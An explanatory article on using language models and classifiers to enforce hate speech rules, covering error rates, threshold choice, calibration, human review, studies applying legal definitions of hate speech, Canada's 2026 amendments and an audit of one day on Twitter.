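# Using AI to Enforce Platform Speech Rules, and the Risk of Fully Automated Regulation of Online Forums

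## How automated enforcement works and how its errors are counted

Automated content moderation uses software to find posts that break a website's rules and, often, to act on them. Platform speech rules are the limits a site sets on what its users may post, and the site enforces them by removing posts, showing them to fewer people or penalising accounts. Most large sites prohibit hate speech, meaning speech that attacks or dehumanises people because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion, though platforms and legislatures define it differently. Researchers and companies have proposed software that labels hate speech for use in social media enforcement, in browser add-ons that shield people who receive abuse, and as evidence in court.

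The main argument for automated enforcement is volume. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that the company, which owns both sites, has thousands of reviewers. They cannot read everything. The main argument against automated enforcement is that software makes two kinds of error, missing hate speech and flagging permitted speech, and that an error does more harm when a penalty follows without a human decision.

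### From posting to appeal

When someone posts a comment on Facebook, Meta's software immediately checks it against the rules. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether the comment is hate speech, and a separate system can then delete it, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer.

The prediction is usually a score, and the platform sets one or more thresholds above which the system acts. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described automatic removal when the company's systems were "near-certain" of a violation and a queue for human review when they were less certain. Meta ranks the posts in the queue by how severe the harm might be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, so a vicious comment in an inactive thread can wait behind a milder one that thousands of people are sharing.

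A reviewer who reaches the comment decides whether it stays and records which rule it broke. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, these records become training data for the software, so the model is likely to repeat mistakes that reviewers make consistently.

If the comment comes down, its author should get a notice and the chance to appeal. In the hate speech pages of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta promises an appeal except where there are "extreme safety concerns", and it also restores posts when it discovers its own errors. The appeal matters because most removals happen automatically, often before anyone else has seen the post, and then the author may be the only person who can notice a mistake.

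### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

A classifier is a model that assigns a post to a category, usually by giving it a score. Traditionally, a company builds one by writing guidelines, paying people to label thousands of posts under them, and training the model until its labels match theirs. The model is trained only on examples of how people applied the guidelines, not on the guidelines themselves, so if the guidelines change, the company needs to collect new labels and retrain it.

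The labels also depend on the definition the labellers had in mind. *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a research survey by Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), notes that some messages in one hate speech dataset would not count as hate speech under the definitions used for two others. It also cites researchers who disputed 10% to 15% of the human labels in two widely used datasets. A classifier can score very well against labels like these and still misapply the platform's rule.

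A large language model (LLM), a general text model that can follow written instructions, allows a different approach, which Palla and colleagues (2025) call *Policy-as-Prompt*. The platform gives the model the text of the rule along with the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the platform also includes an instruction, uses the model's output to get a probability that the post is a violation, and compares that probability with a threshold. The platform still needs a threshold, but it can change its rule by editing a paragraph instead of relabelling examples. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), who built a small model of this kind called *CoPE*, describe the change as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task.

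*Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes to a policy's phrasing or presentation can alter decisions about the same content. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested a similar effect on four models. Paraphrasing the instruction left the overall direction of a model's errors unchanged in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", which should make no difference, reversed the direction in four. The direction of error is a coarse measure because individual decisions can change without affecting it.

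Error rates also vary widely between models given identical instructions. Hu's test drew about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, half of them harmful and half benign. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, flagged 85% of the benign items, including a sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that public schools should not admit disabled children. OpenAI's more recent gpt-5.4-mini did much better than either, flagging 10% of the benign items and missing 19% of the harmful ones. Those error rates are still high enough to matter, as the arithmetic below shows.

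### Platform rules and the law

A user who breaks a platform's rule can lose a post or an account. Breaking the criminal law can lead to prosecution and punishment, and if a user breaks the civil law, for instance by defaming someone, the injured person can sue. Platform rules and laws do not always prohibit the same speech. For example, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits Holocaust denial. An American who posts it on Facebook breaks Meta's rule but commits no crime, because the First Amendment protects the statement. In Germany, the same post can be a criminal offence.

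Content can also break the law without breaking a platform's rules. Meta's policy covers attacks on people but generally allows attacks on "concepts or institutions", whereas German criminal law has an offence of reviling religious faiths. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counted over 27 million restrictions in the second half of 2025 on content that violated local law but not the company's own standards. Many of these were automatic blocks in particular countries.

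*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, covers 1,276,731 comments collected from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden in the summer of 2023. Of these, 43,497 disappeared within two weeks. Legal experts judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments lawful, depending on the country and site. The think tank interprets this as a sign of over-removal. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and spam can break a site's rules while being legal. But the figures do show that deletion is a very poor indicator of illegality, and the same is true of the output of a model trained on a platform's decisions.

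### Counting the errors

A false positive is a permitted post that the system flags as a violation. A false negative is a violating post that the system does not flag. Recall is the share of all violating posts that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the system flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged posts that are permitted, and the two can differ greatly.

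A hypothetical forum receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 0.3% are hateful. That 0.3% is the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rules before any screening (a later section covers the rate researchers measured for a day on Twitter). The forum therefore receives 3,000 hateful posts and 997,000 permitted ones. A classifier with 90% recall catches 2,700 of the hateful posts. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 19,940 permitted posts. Of its 22,640 flags, 2,700 are correct, a precision of about 12%.

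| Per day | False positive rate 2% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Missed hateful posts | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 19,940 | 997 |
| All flags | 22,640 | 3,697 |
| Precision | about 12% | about 73% |

Cutting the false positive rate twentyfold, to 0.1%, raises precision to about 73%, so more than a quarter of the flags are still wrong. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the forum would need a false positive rate of about 0.03%.

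In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In this formula, precision depends on the share of posts that are hateful, so a good test result may not carry over to a live site. On a test set that is half hateful, the classifier with the 2% false positive rate would have a precision of almost 98%. Accuracy is also misleading when hateful posts are rare. This classifier labels about 98% of the forum's posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label about 99.7% correctly. Ling and Sheng (2008) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that when one category is rare, a classifier that always picks the common answer is often hard to beat on accuracy.

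Precision can also mislead when reported alone. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that a model called Laya had 72.3% precision and 6.1% recall on a hate speech test set. At that recall, it would catch 183 of the forum's 3,000 hateful posts.

Meta's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured as a share of all content or only of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) said that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content and that about one in ten of its removals was wrong. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These averages cover every kind of violation and include decisions by human reviewers as well as software, so they are a poor measure of automated hate speech enforcement. Meta's *False Positive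 Volume* (2025) warns against applying overall precision to a single policy area, because the company acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than ten million items for violence and incitement.

Automated systems wrongly flag some kinds of posts more than others. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) inspected the tweets that scored highest for hate. The largest group of false positives was profane or aggressive posts that targeted no protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, as people do when they report abuse they have received.

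### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule for choosing it. Let p be the probability that a post is a violation, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the post alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

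(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. If the penalty is a permanent ban, and the forum considers a wrongful ban nine times as bad as a failure to ban, the threshold is 0.9. If the action is a warning label that readers can click through, and the forum considers an unlabelled hateful post nine times as bad as a needless label, the threshold is 0.1. A post with p = 0.6 should get the label, but its author should keep the account. Whether a model is accurate enough to moderate a forum therefore depends on the penalty.

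The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 60% of posts scored 0.6 should be violations. LLM scores are often poorly calibrated. All six general-purpose models that Hu examined in detail were overconfident, but dividing the log-odds of each score by a constant reduced the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best constant was 9.0, which lowers a raw score of 0.99 to roughly 0.62. A post that seemed far above the threshold for a ban is then well below it.

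Even a calibrated score is accurate only at the base rate used to calibrate it. Elkan derives the adjustment for a different base rate, assuming that hateful posts and permitted posts each look the same in both settings and only their proportions differ. A score of 0.9 that is correct on a test set where half the posts are hateful corresponds to a probability of about 2.6% on the forum, where 0.3% of posts are hateful. A platform that skips this adjustment could ban people on evidence too weak to justify even a label.

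The costs of errors are harder to determine. Elkan notes that they need not be monetary but must be measured from a common baseline. In moderation, a false positive harms the person whose permitted post is removed, while a false negative harms the target of abuse. Measurement cannot settle how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed threat, and a single figure for each type of error ignores the difference between deleting a joke and deleting a witness's account of a massacre. A platform's removal threshold still implies a ratio between the two costs, even if the platform never discusses it. If its scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 treats a false positive as four times as bad as a false negative.

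The ratio also affects the choice of model. When harmful content makes up 5% of posts or less and the two errors count equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error of the models Hu compared, although it misses more than half of the harmful items. At the forum's base rate, Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model in the comparison, would become the better choice only if a miss counted as more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm.

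### How much a person decides

Full automation means that a model's output triggers a penalty without a person deciding first. If the penalty is removal and the false positive rate is 2%, a fully automated system would remove 19,940 permitted posts from the forum every day.

Triage uses the same scores to decide which posts people review first, and people decide whether to remove them. Wrong flags then take up reviewers' time instead of automatically removing acceptable posts. If a reviewer can handle 500 posts in a shift, 22,640 flags require about 45 reviewers a day. A large company can afford that, but most volunteer-run forums can't. Triage also doesn't catch the 300 hateful posts that the classifier never flagged, and reviewers will make mistakes of their own.

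Automated action with later appeal is still full automation when the penalty is applied, but users can object afterwards and may have mistakes reversed. Kiritchenko and colleagues consider the chance to appeal to a human essential wherever decisions are automatic, but an appeal helps only the people who make one. If a tenth of the forum's wrongly treated authors appealed and all of them won, 1,994 posts would be restored and 17,946 would stay down. Appeals also do not always reach a person. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta reserves the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts for people, but for removed posts it promises an appeal without specifying who or what will decide it. European and British law also require some human review.

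Many systems combine these arrangements with two thresholds. They act automatically on posts that score above the upper one, take no action on posts below the lower one, and send those in between to human reviewers. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) chooses the pair of thresholds that sends the fewest posts to reviewers while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging at most 10% of non-hateful posts. Those limits may suit an experiment, but wrongly flagging 10% of the forum's permitted posts would mean 99,700 wrong flags a day.

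The middle band helps only if the decisions a model is unsure about are also the ones it tends to get wrong. When Hu assumed that people would review the least confident half of each model's decisions, the error rate on the remaining half fell to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, from 13.6% overall, but stayed at 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Reviewing half of the decisions would also mean checking 500,000 posts a day on the forum. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) try to use less of reviewers' time. They train a second model to predict when an LLM moderator is likely to be wrong, and pass a case to a person when the expected cost of the error justifies the cost of the review.

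## A 2023 proposal to detect hate speech by its legal definitions

Someone has to choose the rule, whether a person or a model makes the final decision. Many hate speech datasets use definitions that their creators wrote for research and that no court or platform enforces. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) proposed using definitions backed by penalties instead. They collected eleven such definitions, recruited law students to label posts by them, and measured how well 2023 language models could reproduce the students' labels.

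### The eleven definitions

Two of the definitions come from the Canadian Criminal Code. Section 318 prohibits advocating genocide, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, and section 319 covers public incitement of hatred. Four more come from the human rights codes of British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan and the Northwest Territories, which prohibit statements likely to expose people to hatred or contempt. Violations of these codes often lead to compensation for the victim and rarely to prison. The other five are the hateful conduct policies of Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Meta and TikTok as of December 2022. (Meta has since changed its policy, as a later section describes.)

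A post counts as "enforceable hate speech" if it violates at least one of the eleven, so a post that broke only Reddit's policy would count even if no law prohibited it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nine of the definitions describe very similar conduct, so the definitions differ mainly in whom they protect. All eleven cover race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and national origin. Only the Northwest Territories' code covers political belief, and only YouTube's policy covers veterans. Reddit, TikTok and YouTube cover immigration status, but the Criminal Code does not.

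### How law students labelled the posts

The ten labellers, whom the paper calls legal experts, were law students who had studied for an average of two years. A law professor supervised the project, and the students had a document with the definitions and relevant case law. At least three students judged each post as violating a definition, not violating one, or unclear, and the majority view became the label. They agreed fairly well in the first round, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.623, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

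Once a majority had found a violation in a post, one student's opinion was enough to label it with a particular definition, such as "advocating genocide."

The first round covered 488 posts from five existing datasets. The students found that 22 of them (4.5%) violated a definition and that 28 were unclear. Luo and colleagues count 39 positives under the datasets' original labels, although their figures for the individual datasets add up to 33. These totals understate the gap, because 418 of the posts were comments from news sites with no earlier hate speech label. Among the other 70, the students found only 12 violations.

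In one post that changed category, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to "someone who can be deported at will". The post had been labelled hateful in an earlier dataset of implicit hate speech. The law students considered it discriminatory, because the writer wanted to deny loans to immigrants, but not hate speech, which Luo and colleagues describe as directly insulting, dehumanising or humiliating someone for a protected attribute. A classifier trained on the earlier labels would learn to flag opinions like this one, and a platform that used it to enforce the law would punish lawful speech.

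### Enlarging the dataset

Twenty-two violations are too few to test a model properly, so Luo and colleagues asked the students to edit posts until they became hate speech, for example by replacing "jerk" with a slur. Students who could not see how to edit a post wrote a new one. This produced 179 edited statements, each checked by two more students. Further violations from one of the earlier datasets brought the collection to 704 posts, of which 165 were violations and 38 were unclear.

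Violations now made up 23.4% of the posts, which was unrealistically high. To lower that share, the researchers added 1,500 Reddit posts that had scored low on similarity to all the known violations. The final set had 2,204 posts, 7.5% of them violations.

Both steps made the test less realistic. At least 143 of the 165 violations were added later, many by students who had a definition in front of them and were trying to write posts that violated it. People who post abuse have no reason to follow the wording of a statute, and some use code words to avoid detection. The added Reddit posts are "easy" negatives, in the paper's term. Remarks like the one about loans, where the legal distinction matters most, are a small part of the final set. The 7.5% violation rate is still 25 times the base rate of the hypothetical forum in the previous section.

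### What the models of 2023 could do

The paper reports its results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An overall score for the three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "unclear") can be calculated in two ways. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three categories' F1 scores, so the 38 unclear posts count for as much as the 2,001 permitted ones. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before calculating a single score. When every post gets exactly one answer, micro-F1 equals accuracy (the share of posts labelled correctly), so it has the same weakness when violations are rare.

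GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had the best results, with a micro-F1 of 92.5 and a macro-F1 of 41.4. A program that always answered "no violation" would have a micro-F1 almost as high, at 90.8, because it would be right about 2,001 of the 2,204 posts. Its macro-F1 would be only 31.7, because its F1 would be about 95 for permitted posts and zero for the other two categories.

| System | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
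|---|---|---|
| Always "no violation" (calculated) | 90.8 | 31.7 |
| Random answers | 46.3 | 22.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large, after self-training | 90.1 | 32.0 |
| GPT-3.5, all definitions in one prompt | 77.0 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4, all definitions in one prompt | 92.5 | 41.4 |

RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model, shows how misleading micro-F1 can be. Its score rose from 8.5 to 90.1 after the researchers trained it on posts that GPT-4 had labelled and on its own most confident predictions. They took the improvement as a sign that GPT-4's labels were good. But the model's average recall across the three categories was 33.3%, the same as if it had found every post in one category and none in the others, so it had most likely learned to answer "no" nearly every time.

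GPT-4 beat the constant answer by almost ten points on macro-F1, so it could recognise some violations. GPT-3.5 did not beat the constant answer on either measure, and its results depended heavily on the format of the question. When the researchers gave it one definition at a time and combined its answers by majority vote, its micro-F1 was 27.1 instead of 77.0.

In a second test, the models had to identify which of the definitions each post violated. GPT-3.5 found 96.5% of the violations, but its precision was 30.0%, so about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Asking it to explain its answers reduced precision to 19.1%. GPT-4, which was also asked for explanations, found 67.7% of the violations with a precision of 43.9%.

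These figures allow a rough estimate of how GPT-4 would perform on a real forum. Random guessing had a precision of 6.0% in this test, which implies that about 6% of the possible pairs of post and definition were violations. GPT-4's false positive rate must then have been about 5.5%. On the hypothetical forum, where 0.3% of posts are hateful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of under 4%. This estimate could be too pessimistic, because ordinary posts may be easier to judge than toxic news comments.

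GPT-4 could also find a violation but get the offence wrong. One post called women "objects" and told the reader to "just buy another one". The students classed it as wilful promotion of hatred, but GPT-4 cited section 318, advocating genocide, as well as section 319, on the grounds that the post promoted hatred and disrespect towards women. Nothing in the post calls for killing anyone. The error might not matter to a platform that would delete the post anyway, but it would matter a great deal to a prosecutor.

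There were other errors like this one. Luo and colleagues compared the protected groups that GPT-4 mentioned in its explanations with those the students had identified, dividing the number of groups on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 38.4%. Matching groups by keyword may have missed some agreement, but the researchers also concluded that the models' explanations lacked sound reasoning.

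### The proposed uses and the warning

In their ethics statement, Luo and colleagues suggest three uses for such a system. Social media companies could use it to deal with hate speech. Legal definitions might help them with the most egregious posts and provide some legal justification for acting. The system's output could "perhaps" even serve as evidence in court. The third use is a free tool, such as a browser add-on, for people who may have been victims of hate speech. They would enter a post's text, and the system would identify the relevant laws and determine whether the post was hate speech.

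In the statement, Luo and colleagues also write that a false negative could lead to "disastrous real-world violence" against the targeted group, and that a false positive could bring someone more severe consequences than they deserve, which would weaken users' confidence and morale. They consider these outcomes unlikely "with sufficient human intervention", because they designed the system to assist human investigations. But they warn that others could use the same methods to fully automate the regulation of their platforms, with immediate consequences for users. If those operators were overconfident in the model's predictions or did not understand its limitations, its failures could cause severe harm.

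The argument relies heavily on human intervention, but the experiments only compare models' outputs with labels. No reviewer worked with those outputs, so the paper provides no evidence of how many errors people would catch or how much intervention would be enough.

The results give some support to platforms using AI for triage. A reviewer who read everything GPT-3.5 flagged would see nearly all the violations, but would also read more than two wrong flags for each correct one. That ratio would be far higher on a real forum, where violations are rarer. Automatic removal is much harder to defend, since at a precision of 30% or 44% most of the removals would be wrong.

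The browser tool has no reviewer. Someone who has just received abuse would get the model's answer directly and might not have the legal knowledge to see that a charge of advocating genocide is absurd. A false positive would not delete anyone's post, but it could send the user to the police with a hopeless complaint, and a false negative could discourage a justified one. (A later section looks at the browser tools that already exist.)

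The model's use as evidence in court has the least support. A court has to decide which offence the speaker committed and whether the speaker acted wilfully, and the text of a post is often not enough to determine wilfulness. Even if the model worked perfectly by the paper's own standard, it would only predict how a panel of law students would vote. A later section discusses whether a court would admit that prediction.

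### Later work on legal definitions

GPT-4 is long out of date and newer models might do much better, but a model can only be as good as the labels researchers judge it by, and people with legal training often disagree about hate speech. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with backgrounds in criminal law, criminology and European law to judge 100 hateful posts under Greek, Italian and UK law. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law. The three agreed that a post was prosecutable in only four cases under Greek law, nine under Italian law and eight under UK law.

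One of the disputed posts read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two of the judges saw no clear racial motive. The third considered the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border wall, and found the post prosecutable. The students in the 2023 project had an easier task because they only had to agree on whether a post violated at least one of eleven definitions, and most of the posts violated none.

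Splitting the legal question into smaller ones can make labels more consistent. Zufall (2022) showed in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* that even people without legal training could label posts consistently when they decided separately, for instance, which group a post targeted and what it did to that group. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) then tested four language models in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, using 150 invented posts from the same dataset and the offence of incitement to hatred under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code. Legal experts had an F1 of 0.95 on this task, and laypeople using the smaller questions had 0.76. The best kappa between any model and the experts was 0.41, while the experts' own kappa was 0.79.

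Ludwig and colleagues also tested prompts that cited the wrong law. Cohere's Command R+ agreed with the experts' hate speech labels better when the prompt cited section 123, which covers trespass (a kappa of 0.52), than when it cited section 130, the relevant law (0.32). Its kappa was 0.41 for section 1000, which does not exist. Its answers apparently depended on how hateful the posts were and not on the section cited. Adding the text of the statute to the prompt largely solved the problem for Command R+ but not for Qwen 2, the other model in this test. A plausible answer to a question about a law is therefore weak evidence that the model has applied that law.

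One remedy is to take the legal reasoning away from the model. In a system tested by von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, a legal researcher first turns section 130(1) into a tree of yes-or-no questions, which took about seven or eight hours. A language model answers each question separately:

- Does the post incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures?
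- Does it target a protected group?
- Is it suited to disturbing the public peace?

Ordinary software then combines the answers, and a "no" to any of the three means the post does not break this provision. For example, a post in the dataset that calls for wiping out ethnic Germans meets the first two conditions but, on von Cossel's analysis, fails the third, because a majority population does not face a realistic threat of exclusion.

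The tree greatly reduced false positives. With it, three of the six models reached precision of 80% to 86% and recall of 82% to 89% on 868 posts. With ordinary prompts, precision ranged from 28% to 49%, and adding detailed legal definitions did not reliably improve it. For instance, most models given ordinary prompts flagged Holocaust denial, which is an offence under a subsection they had not been asked about. But GPT-5 mini found only 14% of the violations when using the tree.

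The labels in that test came from laypeople, and the results against a legal expert's labels were weaker. Of 102 posts, GPT-4o with the tree caught eight of the nine violations and wrongly flagged five of the other 93. Nine violations are too few for a firm estimate, and von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, whose method the study evaluates. Still, the five wrong flags are a false positive rate of about 5%, and at that rate wrong flags would outnumber correct ones on a forum where hate speech is rare.

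More recent models still make many errors on a related task. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested several on detecting violations of the German laws against insult and defamation, which protect a person's honour and do not require an attack on a protected characteristic. About 13% of their 3,263 tweets were criminally relevant. Four open models, each with its best prompt, missed between 26% and 57% of these, and most of the tweets they flagged were not criminally relevant.

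OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.440 when the prompt gave only the numbers and titles of the offences. Always answering "not criminal" would have scored about 0.47. When the researchers split the offences into steps and added examples, GPT-5.5 improved to 0.716. They had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models might be able to score higher. Gnadt and colleagues recommend the open models for triage but not for unsupervised moderation.

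In the German studies, Ludwig and colleagues found that putting more detailed legal knowledge in the prompt made results worse on average, while Gnadt and colleagues found that it generally helped. The studies used different models and covered different offences, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. A developer would have to test each combination of model and law separately.

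### Canada's 2026 amendments

The law behind the 2023 dataset has also changed. The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026) amended section 319 of the Criminal Code from 18 July 2026. The section now defines hatred as an "intense and extreme" emotion clearly linked to vilification and detestation. Under the amended section, a statement does not incite or promote hatred "solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". The bill also repealed a defence for opinions on religious subjects or texts, and created an offence of wilfully promoting hatred by displaying certain symbols in public, including two Nazi symbols and a noose.

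The new definition may change little in practice because, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Canada's stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026), it reflects Supreme Court decisions that courts across the country already apply. The repeal of the religious defence is more controversial. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported fears that biblical passages condemning homosexual acts could now count as wilful promotion of hatred. The Department responds that the law does not criminalise religious teaching and that prosecutors must still prove that the speaker wilfully promoted hatred.

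The word "humiliates" is a problem for the dataset because Luo and colleagues described hate speech in law as including direct humiliation, and humiliation alone does not meet the amended test in section 319. A humiliating post could still violate a provincial code or a platform's policy. A developer can easily update the text of section 319 in a prompt, but would need lawyers to review the old labels to find out whether a model applies the new text correctly.

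## An audit of one day on Twitter: full automation compared with human review

Like most tests of hate speech detection, the 2023 legal dataset contains many posts that its creators chose or wrote, so it can't show how a model would perform on an ordinary day. A random sample of real posts can, but it has to be huge to contain much hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) built such a sample from one day on Twitter in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company (now X). They used it to measure how much hate speech Twitter removed, how well software could have found it, and how much it would have cost to have people check the software's suggestions.

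### The sample and its labels

The sample comes from an existing collection of all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted over 24 hours on 21 September 2022, each captured about ten minutes after posting. Tonneau and colleagues dropped the retweets and drew 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 15,000 per language, favouring tweets that had quickly attracted likes, replies, retweets or quotes, to study the hate speech people were most likely to see. They did the same for India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, bringing the total to 540,000 tweets.

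Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. A tweet was hateful if it promoted violence against a protected group or directly attacked one. Insults and profanity aimed at anyone else counted as offensive, and the policy on hateful conduct did not prohibit them.

Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 (another measure that corrects for chance), so the paper's first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. In one check of 423 hateful tweets, all three annotators had chosen that label for 103, and only one annotator had chosen it for 169. Many of the final labels therefore depend on the first author's review rather than on a consensus.

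On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, almost exactly the base rate of the hypothetical forum in the first section. The share ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Together, the eight languages had about 225,000 hateful tweets a day. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

These figures depend heavily on the definition of hate speech. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled tweets from the same day under a broader definition that included attacks on political groups, and found that 0.7% were hateful. "Greens are vermin", for example, is hate speech under this definition but not under Twitter's policy. The definition made an especially large difference in German, where 1.0% of tweets were hateful under the broader definition and 0.25% under Twitter's policy.

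### What Twitter removed

Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random samples for the eight languages, 144 (20.4%) were gone. Twitter's data did not show whether the company or the author had deleted a tweet, so Twitter may have removed a much smaller share. The company had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets, but it may have suspended some of them for other posts.

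Twitter was much stricter about other violations. In the part of the sample that annotators also checked for scams and sexual content, 56% of scam tweets and 50% of adult tweets had disappeared. After adjusting for language and the characteristics of the tweet and account, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, and adult tweets were 17 points more likely. The gap for scams only fell to 27.5 points when Tonneau and colleagues also adjusted for signs of automation, such as very frequent posting. This suggests that little of the gap arises because scams often come from automated accounts, which are easier to spot.

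In its policy, Twitter promised tougher action on more severe violations, but the audit found no sign of it. Of the 60 tweets that called for violence, 12 (20%) had disappeared, the same share as for other hateful tweets. With so few tweets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%. Hateful tweets with more early engagement were also no more likely to disappear.

Twitter enforced its hate speech rule weakly, but the researchers go a little too far when they also conclude that it removed hateful tweets no more often than neutral ones. In the language samples, Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of the other users, but Arabic distorts the comparison. Twitter had suspended 27% of the other Arabic-language users and only 12% of those with a hateful tweet. In six of the eight languages, users with a hateful tweet had the higher suspension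 rate. In the four country samples, Twitter suspended 8.8% of users with a hateful tweet and 3.3% of the others, and hateful tweets were about six percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones.

The audit could have missed tweets that Twitter deleted within ten minutes of posting. To see whether this was likely, the researchers searched the full day's tweets for nine phrases that call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people. Only five of the 90 matches were real calls for violence. Those five suggest that Twitter was not immediately blocking even the most obvious cases. The search also shows that simple keyword filters work badly, since one that deleted every match would have had a precision of about 6%, even with phrases this explicit.

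Removal rates may also be low partly because nobody reported some of the hateful tweets, rather than because Twitter reviewed them all and decided to keep them. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly chosen hateful posts to Twitter and found that reporting made removal more likely. The audit has no data on reports, so it can't show how much this affected its results.

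### Testing full automation

To test whether software alone could have done better, Tonneau and colleagues ran up to five popular open-source classifiers for each language, along with Perspective API, a widely used Google service that scores text for toxicity. They did not retrain any of these models. Each model scored every tweet in the random sample, and the researchers compared the scores with the annotators' labels.

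They then simulated automatic removal at every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision, and plotting one against the other gives a precision-recall curve. A system suitable for full automation would have a point on its curve where both are high.

None of the models had such a point in any language. The paper summarises each curve by its average precision, roughly the area under it. To calculate this, one sorts the tweets from highest to lowest score and averages the precision at each hateful tweet. If a list had three hateful tweets, in positions 1, 4 and 10, the precisions would be 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision would be 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the base rate.

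| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Base rate | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 |

Perspective API had the best score in all eight languages, even though it does not officially support Turkish. In English, its ranking was over 50 times better than a random one, which is impressive but not nearly good enough for automatic removal. The figures are imprecise because the samples contain so few hateful tweets. They are also slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best model for each language using the same tweets they used to calculate its reported score.

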